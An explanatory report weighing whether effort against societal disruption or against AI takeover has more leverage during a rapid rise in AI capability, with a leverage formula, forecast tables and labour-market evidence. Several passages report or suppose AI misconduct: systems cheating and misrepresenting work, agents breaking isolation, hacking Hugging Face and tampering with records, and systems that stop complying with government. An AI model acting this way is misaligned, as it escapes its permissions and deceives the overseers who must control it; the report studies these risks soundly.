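# Societal Disruption or AI Takeover: Where Intervention Has More Leverage During a Rapid Rise in AI Capability

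## The two dangers and the question of where effort counts

A rapid capability increase is a period in which advances in artificial intelligence (AI) that would once have taken years arrive within months or a few years. People who expect such a period worry about two kinds of harm. Societal disruption is harm to work, income, politics, public knowledge or security caused by the pace and spread of AI, without AI systems seizing control. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not do what people intend gain control that humans cannot take back. Most of the people and money available for either problem can go to only one at a time, and researchers disagree about which deserves more.

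### How AI could speed up its own development

More money, more chips or a better training method could each cause a rapid increase in AI capability. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems drive the increase by doing the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. As AI systems get better at research, they enlarge the research workforce, which then builds even better AI systems.

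Earlier technologies had such loops too. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. But a new chip often has to wait years for factories, while an improved AI system can resume research almost at once. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, list four things that could slow the loop: easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and training a large model can take three months or more. They think the loop could overcome all four, though estimates of the resulting speed rest on limited data and simplified models.

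In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compress the century after 1925 into ten years to show what living through such a period would be like. Physicists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926, and an atomic bomb goes off about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If everything sped up equally, history would only run faster, but better technology does not make people think or negotiate ten times as fast. So MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine technology keeping its historical pace while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Much of the concern about disruption is that institutions would have too little time for the decisions they face.

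### How much AI research AI systems now do

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, distinguishes two terms that news coverage often confuses. In AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026, "AI R&D automation" means the growing delegation of research work to AI, and "recursive self-improvement" means full automation, with no human needed. AI R&D automation is well under way, but recursive self-improvement has not happened, because people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

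OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), posted on 18 November, gives some of the newest figures. In October the company's AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own tools. The company also warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

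Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, uses a different measure. It reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. The 26% figure is also self-reported, and Claude itself did the grading. Vlădescu (2026) recounts in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* that one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents for some 15,000 research activities, and other Claude agents worked out how much AI had contributed to each.

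METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, has provided a partial outside check. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. However, outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The judgement of a careful outside group is still stronger evidence than a company's word, though weaker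 than a result that others can reproduce.

None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion yet. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains were not yet large enough to set one off, although newer systems were probably getting close. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a rough threshold, which is that planners who assume a slow course should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% is about half of that, if one accepts its method of counting. AI has been slower to take over the ideas in research than the labour. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had worked out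 ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, and one credited the assistant with key insights.

### Alignment, and what it leaves open

Whether all this AI labour is a help or a threat depends first on alignment, meaning whether the AI reliably pursues what its designers or users intend. Suppose a programming agent is told to make a failing program pass its tests. An aligned agent would fix the program, while a misaligned one might rewrite the tests so that anything passes, then report success. Present systems show some of this behaviour. Chan and colleagues note that they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

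Such failures are a long way from a takeover, which requires misaligned systems that can gain control and prevent people from regaining it. An incident in July 2026 falls somewhere in between. OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, on tests of hacking skill. Agents from the group coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This was not a takeover, because people stayed in control of both companies. Chan and colleagues cite it because more capable systems might keep running outside their developer's computers, where shutting them down would be much harder. They also describe a less visible route to takeover, in which misaligned systems help build their successors and pass on their misalignment.

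Aligning an AI system with its user's intentions does not guarantee that those intentions are good. A system that does exactly what its user wants will also help a user who wants to abolish elections. This is the third danger, a human power grab, in which people use AI to seize power that existing checks would otherwise have denied them. Today anyone who plans a coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse. A government that automates those jobs needs fewer people to agree. A company or faction with secret access to the strongest systems might gain a similar advantage over the institutions meant to restrain it.

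This report treats human power grabs as a form of societal disruption, one with permanent effects. They belong there because the AI systems involved obey someone, so control passes from many people to a few and not to machines. Others classify the dangers differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "human takeover" beside AI takeover as a separate challenge. Chan and colleagues treat the erosion of checks on power as one of three main risks, separate from loss of control over AI and from change that outruns society's ability to adapt. Including power grabs strengthens the case for working on disruption, because their outcomes could last as long as an AI takeover would. Without them, disruption looks much more like several bad decades from which a country can recover.

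The debate also uses the term superhuman AI labour, which means cognitive work by AI systems that exceeds the work of human experts in quality, speed and quantity. Present systems are strongest on quantity. By Anthropic's count, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Researchers at OpenAI, meanwhile, complained that agents lacked a feel for good research and produced material that needed close review. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

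### The same year, with and without trustworthy AI

Suppose that within one year large employers in some country dismiss a fifth of their office staff, starting with beginners. This is plausible. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that junior technical hiring at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%. Tax receipts drop just as claims for unemployment benefit climb. Suppose also that the AI systems doing the work are aligned. The labour ministry asks them to redesign its benefit scheme and has three costed drafts by the afternoon, each with its weak points marked. But the drafts are delayed because Parliament keeps to its own timetable, the benefit offices run on old software, and voters who have just lost their jobs to AI don't want to take its advice. Families use up their savings, some lose their homes, and an opportunist may win the next election. Still, officials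 can trust the advice they get, and mistakes can be corrected within months.

If the same year unfolds with misaligned systems, the layoffs are the same and the three drafts look just as good, because systems that can do a ministry's work can also infer what the ministry wants to see. With too few staff, the ministry lets AI handle benefit payments, then purchasing, then the security of its own network. Every step is a reasonable response to the emergency. Meanwhile, the same systems write most of the code for the next generation and for the software that is supposed to monitor it. The engineers who might have caught a problem have left or stopped reading the code line by line. When someone in government wants to take a function back, the people who used to perform it are gone and the systems no longer comply.

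An observer could not tell the two years apart until late in the second. An extra team of economists would help a good deal in the first year by getting money to households sooner. In the second, it might improve benefit payments for some months but would not affect what decides the outcome. A team that could tell aligned systems from misaligned ones would be enormously valuable in the second year. In the first, its work would confirm that the ministry's trust was well placed, which has some value, though no one would lose their home if the work weren't done. Anyone choosing between the teams beforehand would not know which year is coming.

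### The question

With a fixed budget of people, money and attention, the question is which danger offers more leverage, meaning the expected improvement in outcomes per additional unit of effort, given what others will do anyway. What others will do matters a great deal because they are already acting. OpenAI reports that documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, with much of the growth after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic reports that in one sample week in July about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. Whether 6% is a little or a lot depends on what the next percentage point would achieve, and the size of a danger does not determine that. Work on a smaller harm that is easy to remedy may therefore have more leverage than work on a catastrophe that nobody can make less likely, which has none.

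Superhuman AI labour complicates the calculation because it could take over some of the work. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people who expect very powerful AI commonly believe that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses its power, or alignment succeeds and aligned AI solves everything else. On this view, work on disruption can wait, and nearly all resources should go to preventing takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view, arguing that some problems will arrive before aligned superhuman AI does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only while nobody knows who will hold it.

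The argument for waiting also creates a problem for those who make it, because if AI labour can take over work on disruption, perhaps it can take over work on alignment too. OpenAI hopes so, and its September post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. That would lower the value of much of the alignment research people do today. It would also raise the value of whatever makes the automated researchers trustworthy, since misaligned systems are poorly suited to correcting misalignment. Abundant AI labour can therefore make acting now more or less valuable for either danger, depending on which tasks it can take over and when people can rely on it.

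The work of six people comes up throughout this debate. William MacAskill is a philosopher best known for his writing on the long-term future. He and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at the institute Forethought, have made the fullest case for preparing for more than AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that looks for ways to get useful work out of AI systems that may be misaligned. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, has helped develop this approach, called AI control. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, has written at length on why AI systems might seek power and what it would take to safely use AI labour to reduce that risk. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, became known for forecasting when AI would transform the economy.

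## How leverage is defined and calculated

Suppose a foundation can pay for one more research team for a year. To estimate the team's leverage on a problem, the foundation forecasts the outcome with and without the team, then divides the difference by the team's cost. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, treats this comparison as the key step in valuing research.

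### Size, urgency and probability

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, splits the good done by an extra person or dollar into three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is higher when less effort already goes into the problem, because an extra person or dollar is then a larger percentage increase. Leverage is the product of all three, whereas the size of a problem is scale alone. Ageing, for example, causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health in some way, and few institutes work on its causes. But many scientists think those causes are very hard to stop, so an extra laboratory might achieve little.

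Urgency depends on deadlines. A dismissed clerk with six weeks of savings needs benefit payments within six weeks, but hiring another official does not help the clerk if the existing staff will pay on time. A deadline affects leverage only because the same action is worth less after the deadline passes.

A danger's probability can mislead in the same way, because leverage depends on how far effort reduces that probability. A team that cuts a risk from 2% to 1% prevents more expected harm than one that cuts an equally bad risk from 30% to 29.5%.

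### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Let p be the probability of an AI takeover and v the expected value of a future without one. Value runs from 0, for a future after a takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is then

V = (1 − p)v.

William MacAskill and Philip Trammell use the same kind of product in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the essay series *Better Futures*. They multiply the chance of "surviving", which means avoiding extinction and other catastrophes as well as takeover, by the degree of "flourishing" if humanity survives.

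If some piece of work changes p by Δp and v by Δv, the new value is (1 − p − Δp)(v + Δv). Multiplying this out and subtracting the old value gives −Δp·v + (1 − p)·Δv − Δp·Δv. The last term is the product of two small numbers, so for small changes

ΔV ≈ −Δp·v + (1 − p)·Δv.

The first term is takeover impact, the value gained by lowering the probability of takeover. The second is trajectory impact, the value gained by improving the futures in which no takeover occurs.

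If p = 0.2 and v = 0.5, then V = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Cutting p by one percentage point increases V by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and raising v by one point increases V by 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Work on disruption would therefore have to raise v by 0.005 ÷ 0.8 = 0.00625 to match a one-point cut in takeover risk. Making both one-point changes brings V to 0.81 × 0.51 = 0.4131, a gain only 0.0001 larger than the sum of the separate gains.

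Each term contains the other problem's variable. Preventing a takeover is worth more when the future it saves is better, and improving that future is worth more when it is more likely to happen. A high p therefore directly lowers the value of work on disruption, but it raises the value of work on preventing takeover only if someone can remove the extra risk.

In general, one point off p is worth v ÷ (1 − p) points of v:

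| Probability of takeover | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

When the ratio is above 1, reducing takeover risk by a point is worth more than raising v by a point, and when it is below 1, it is worth less. The two are equal when p and v add up to 1. The case for working on takeover is therefore strongest, point for point, if takeover is likely and a future without one would be very good. Someone who thinks v is 0.1 should value a point of v more highly as long as p is below 90%.

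### What a unit of effort buys

However, the effort needed to change p or v by one point varies. Suppose a team could spend a year either cutting p by 0.002 of a point or raising v by 0.001 of a point. With the values in the worked example, the first gains 0.00001 and the second 0.000008. Takeover work gains more here, even though a point of v is worth more than a point of p. This is true whenever the effort that would add one point to v could instead remove more than (1 − p) ÷ v points of takeover risk, which is 1.6 in this example.

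The choice of p and v also matters less for leverage than for size, where the contrast can be very large. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) assumes an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best achievable one. Removing all risk to survival would then gain 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising v from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. But MacAskill regards tractability, meaning how much progress effort can produce, as the strongest objection to his case.

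In Forethought's supplement, he and Trammell quantify the objection. They estimate that the problem of falling short of a flourishing future is about 100 times as large as that of not surviving, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these estimates favour work on flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Yet they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark of priority", which suggests that they do not much trust the result.

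Their figures for flourishing also cover far more than societal disruption, including questions such as who should own resources outside the solar system and what rights digital minds should have. If disruption accounted for a tenth of the shortfall, MacAskill's 36-fold difference in size would shrink to 3.6-fold. But no one has estimated what share of the shortfall comes from human power grabs and other disruptions.

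The benefit of extra work also depends on how much is already being done. In a later post in his series, Cotton-Barratt argues that expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each doubling adds about the same amount. An extra researcher in a field of 100 would then add about ten times as much as one in a field of 1,000, if a doubling were equally useful in both. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, because whoever defines them can pick out the promising part. It would therefore bias the result to compare the best AI alignment project with average spending on unemployment, or the best plan for preventing coups with average alignment research.

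### Forethought's comparison of short and long timelines

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is the most detailed published attempt to put numbers into this model, though it addresses a different choice. In what they call a rough research note, Mia Taylor and MacAskill ask which timeline, or arrival date for fully automated AI research, people should direct their efforts towards, comparing the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They define leverage as the expected impact if a given date turns out to be right, so a planner still has to multiply it by the probability of that date.

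A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives Taylor and MacAskill's formula as (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb). P is the probability of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future if takeover is avoided. b marks the baseline, such as doing nothing, and x marks the result of the best available action. The formula is exact because its second term includes the small product that the approximation above drops. Taylor and MacAskill assume that nobody can affect the value of a future after a takeover.

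In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely leads. Better software drives a fast intelligence explosion, few governments, and few industries outside software, have adopted much AI, and no binding international agreements exist. Researchers have little time to use AI labour before superintelligence arrives. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, though China might, and society has had about a decade to get used to AI. In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, so people may be able to use a great deal of human-level AI labour during the intelligence explosion.

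Taylor and MacAskill then estimate v for each date. They assume that nearly all expected value lies in futures close to the best achievable, and that reaching such a future requires four successes. First, no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost all the world's resources. Second, the world avoids other catastrophes, such as war or an engineered pandemic. Third, enough people with good enough values hold power. Fourth, those people don't fix their values too early, and they strike bargains with people who hold different ones. Taylor and MacAskill estimate the probability of each success assuming the earlier ones have occurred. They set a fifth factor, the probability of a near-best future after all four successes, at 1 for every date.

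| Factor | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
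| Product as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Some of the inputs are themselves calculated from other estimates. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of an overwhelming lead and thinks such a lead would produce extreme concentration of power about half the time. She gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it has one. The chance of extreme concentration of power is therefore 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. By 2045 she thinks an American coup much less likely, but puts the chance of an overwhelming Chinese lead at 50%. These opposing trends are the main reason the middle date comes out best.

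Taylor's published products make a future without takeover worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027, and MacAskill's make it worth about 1.54 times as much. To be equally valuable, preparing for 2027 would therefore need to produce a 29% or 54% larger cut in takeover risk than preparing for 2035. Taylor's published ratio of 1.93 between 2035 and 2045 should be about 1.75, because her four factors multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 given in the original table. The correction doesn't change the order of the three dates.

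That order is fragile. If Taylor lowered her 2035 estimate for good enough values from 65% to just under 50%, 2027 would rank above 2035. She and MacAskill admit that they might have ranked those two dates the other way if they had made the estimates on another day. They consider the general point, that the value of preventing a takeover depends on the future it saves, more important than the numbers.

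Taylor and MacAskill's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field can start at once, and on short timelines fewer other people will have dealt with the risk before it becomes critical. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that this group could reduce takeover risk enough more on short timelines to outweigh the lower value of the future, and advise the group to focus on dates near 2027.

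They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. With only a year or two left, skilled people would run short before money did, and new projects could not absorb tens of billions of dollars. More time would also let resources grow. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at those rates its resources would grow two- to sixfold over eight years. A slower intelligence explosion might also let funders use large numbers of AI systems as researchers, provided somebody could control them.

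For trajectory impact, they tentatively favour 2045. They expect takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, partly because more people will have worked on preventing it. Improvements to the future are therefore more likely to matter. But they cannot say whether such improvements would be easier or harder to achieve by then, because better understanding would help while having less influence over whoever leads AI development would hurt.

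Taylor and MacAskill compare dates, so using their numbers to compare takeover with disruption extends their work. If p is 0.2, work on disruption would have to raise v by about a quarter of a point to match a one-point cut in takeover risk on Taylor's 2027 value for v, and by about a twentieth of a point on MacAskill's. Neither estimated how far such work would raise v, and their definition of v leaves out much of what people fear from disruption. Ten years of badly handled unemployment, for example, would lower v only by changing who holds power, what people value, or whether a war breaks out.

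### Harm to people living through the transition

The basic formula counts only effects on the long-run future, so it gives no value to a programme that spares millions of families a decade of poverty unless the programme also changes that future. MacAskill and Trammell are explicit about this choice in Forethought's supplement. They divide expected value into a part before 2100 and a part after it, then set the earlier part aside on the basis of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in choosing between actions.

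Someone who rejects that view can add a term to the formula:

ΔU ≈ −Δp·v + (1 − p)·Δv + w·Δt.

Here U is total expected value and t is the wellbeing of people living through the transition. The weight w converts t into the same units as v, and its size depends on one's ethics. It is almost zero for someone who counts every possible future person equally, because far more people might live over the next million years than the billions alive today. If someone thinks people owe more to their contemporaries than to distant generations, w may be large enough for the last term to determine which intervention has more leverage. The last term has no factor of (1 − p) because a payment that keeps a family in its home has already helped them, even if a takeover follows.

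Giving more weight to living people can still favour work on preventing takeover, because a takeover would harm them too. If it killed everyone alive, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. If $100 million cut the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it would still save 80,000 lives in expectation, and few programmes for the unemployed could match that at the same cost. MacAskill and Trammell make a similar calculation for the United States, whose government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill thinks special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival.

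The calculation for takeover depends on whether $100 million can lower the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point and whether a takeover would kill people. Nobody knows either, and misaligned systems might take control and leave most people alive. The effects of a benefit payment are much easier to predict. Someone who gives extra weight to reliable help, or to those who are worst off now, can reasonably prefer the payment even when its expected value is lower.

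### Conclusions that do not depend on exact numbers

Almost every number in these calculations is a guess, and Taylor describes several of hers as "illegible guesses". Multiplying guesses makes any single result look more precise than it is, but some conclusions hold across a wide range of inputs.

Suppose p is between 5% and 50%, and v is between 0.04, slightly below MacAskill's estimate for 2045, and 0.9. Reducing takeover risk by one point is then worth as much as raising v by somewhere between 0.04 and 1.8 points, so these ranges alone don't show whether the next team should work on takeover or disruption. They are still enough to decide lopsided cases. If the effort that would add one point to v could instead remove 24 points of takeover risk, takeover work is better throughout the range. If it could remove only half a point, disruption work is always better. MacAskill and Trammell think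 that tractability may differ by a factor of 10 to 100, so lopsided cases are quite possible, and finding out what effort achieves could help more with the choice than refining estimates of p.

Within this range, disagreement about p matters less than disagreement about v. Raising p from 5% to 50% cuts the value of a one-point gain in v by almost half, while raising v from 0.04 to 0.9 makes a one-point reduction in takeover risk more than 20 times as valuable. For someone who puts p at 95%, improving the future without takeover is worth only a twentieth of what it would be if there were no takeover risk, so the main reason to work on disruption is to help people during the transition.

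Averaging over good and bad worlds causes a different kind of error. Forethought's supplement gives an example with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a surviving future is worth 19%. In the badly run world, the risk is 38% and a surviving future is worth 1%. The averages are a 20% risk and a value of 10%. But 95% of the preventable catastrophes occur in the badly run world, so the average future that prevention saves is worth only 1.9%. Takeover impact would then be about a fifth of what the simple formula gives.

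MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that the correlation could run the other way. For example, if algorithms can become far more efficient, takeover may be more likely and the future at stake more valuable. Their numerical example also assumes that prevention works equally well in both worlds. But a safety method can prevent takeover only if developers adopt it, and developers in a badly run world may not. If only the well-run world adopts it, each takeover it prevents saves a future worth 19%, nearly twice the average, though there are far fewer takeovers there to prevent.

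## Which disruptions do lasting damage

The lasting damage from a disruption is the harm that would remain if trustworthy superhuman AI labour became available some years after the disruption began. In the formula for leverage, this harm lowers v, the value of a future without takeover, and only this harm can be as permanent as a takeover. Harm that ends when such labour becomes available counts mainly towards t, the wellbeing of people living through the transition.

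Some harm lasts because no amount of skill can repair it. For example, a new vaccine can't bring back people who have already died. Other harm would be easy to repair, but lasts because the people who control the AI labour don't want to repair it. A dictator who has closed parliament won't use his AI lawyers to reopen it, however many he has and however capable they are.

### Lost wages and lost careers

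Suppose a clerk loses $45,000, a year's wages. If superhuman AI labour later makes the country much richer, the government could easily afford to repay the whole sum with interest. The payment would come too late to save a house the bank had already taken or a marriage that had broken up over money, but it would still help, because most of the harm came from a lack of cash.

Losing a career costs more. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used state pay records to follow experienced workers in Pennsylvania through the layoffs of the early 1980s. Five or more years later, those who had left shrinking firms still earned about 25% less than expected. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) added up such losses over twenty years for American men. A man who lost his job in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his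 old earnings if it happened when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. A sudden wave of AI layoffs could therefore cost each worker more than the same number of layoffs spread over a decade.

The wealth produced by superhuman labour could replace lost income, but it could not give a 55-year-old back the ten years she spent in worse jobs, or her standing in a trade that no longer exists. Some of this harm would last for the rest of her life, but little of it would outlast her generation unless people lost their political influence along with their jobs.

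### What has happened to young workers so far

AI has not yet caused mass layoffs across the economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines ADP payroll records for a fixed set of American firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could do, then divides them into five groups.

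Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

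The gap comes from firms hiring fewer beginners. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The Pennsylvania results are therefore an imperfect guide, because a beginner whom no firm hires has no established wage to lose but misses the early years in which people learn a profession.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a pattern that suggests AI may have caused the gap, though they do not claim that it did. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude users mostly hand over whole tasks, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly use Claude to help with their own work. The link between automation and falling employment is strongest for the youngest workers and weakens steadily with age.

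Remote work, rather than AI, may explain why firms are hiring fewer beginners. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) combines records of 243 million new hires with 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77). Beginners are harder to supervise remotely and learn more slowly, so firms have less reason to hire them.

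When Lambert and Schindler model exposure to remote work and exposure to AI separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work persists, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. They also find that firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

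The timing partly supports their account. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who says junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT was released. It also describes a New York Fed analysis that linked the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI did not explain it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, although they are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

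Brynjolfsson and colleagues have partial answers. In firms with records back to 2018, they find that employment of the youngest workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work still leaves a difference of 15 points. Exposed occupations gained ground during the pandemic but had returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the later fall did more than reverse their pandemic gains.

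Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens their result more, leaving a difference of about 9 points. With controls for education, remote work and interest rates together, the difference is 8 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The education control is hard to interpret, because AI may do its damage by performing the kind of work people learn at university. If so, controlling for education removes part of the effect economists want to measure.

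The two explanations may be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic broke junior jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks. If so, remote work started the decline and made it easier for AI to continue it.

AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but nobody has established by how much. Even if AI caused the full 19% gap, that would be a serious harm to one age group rather than a permanent loss for humanity. We also cannot tell from these figures what a rapid increase in AI capability would do. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, and they say their results do not rule out large effects of AI on work.

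### Pandemics, wars and coups

If an engineered virus killed 100 million people before superhuman labour arrived, AI systems could later design vaccines and help rebuild hospitals, but the deaths would be permanent. The effect on the long-run future is less clear. Europe lost perhaps a third or more of its people to the Black Death, but its population and institutions recovered. A pandemic greatly lowers v only if it kills nearly everyone or if survivors build a much worse society than they would have otherwise.

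Wars can do that with far fewer deaths, because they can settle who governs. If two countries fight while both are close to building superhuman AI, the winner alone may decide how anyone uses it. Rebuilding the loser's cities might take a few years, while the political result lasts indefinitely.

A coup affects control directly. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, soldiers refused to shoot, officials stopped cooperating or the economy collapsed. AI could weaken all of these checks, even the ruler's death, since he could leave instructions for AI systems to enforce afterward.

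AI is less certain to make coups easier to start. Plotters would need fewer accomplices, but *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) points out that programmers can also write an automated army's software to limit who may give it orders, and leaves the net effect open. Even if coups became rarer, a ruler who seized power in one could keep it much longer, since the same software would then accept only that ruler's orders.

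A coup in one country would leave rival countries with their own AI labour. It would do lasting damage comparable to an AI takeover only if the new rulers also gained a lasting lead over other countries, or if other countries decided to leave them alone.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could be gradually disempowered, losing influence step by step as economies, states and cultures stop needing people, even if no AI system ever plots to seize control. For example, a country can hold every election on time while its citizens have less and less say.

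The argument starts from why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and institutions also depend on people. Firms need them as both workers and customers, since about 60% of American GDP pays for labour and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers, so one that ruined every community that adopted it would eventually die out.

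History only partly supports the premise that being needed protects people. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved and still treated them brutally, so being needed protects people only if they can withhold their work. Democracies also pay pensions to millions of people whose labour no employer wants. A defender of the premise can answer that pensioners can vote, and that their votes count because officials, judges and soldiers would resist a government that ignored those votes. On that view, protection depends less on ordinary jobs than on the jobs that keep a government within the law.

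The next step in the argument is that AI removes this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI could compete for that work too. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed this up, because a company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and an army that waits may lose a war. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely. All this assumes that AI becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, including physical work, where progress has been slower.

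If that happens, people lose influence. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens, and automated police make protest easier to contain. When AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may no longer understand it well enough to challenge it. Existing bad incentives also become more dangerous, because a media company that profits from keeping people on their screens, for example, will get better at doing so.

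Kulveit and colleagues then explain why institutions may fail to correct one another. An AI company can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, earn more, and lobby harder. Remedies can also shift the problem. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state instead of employers, just as the state stops depending on them.

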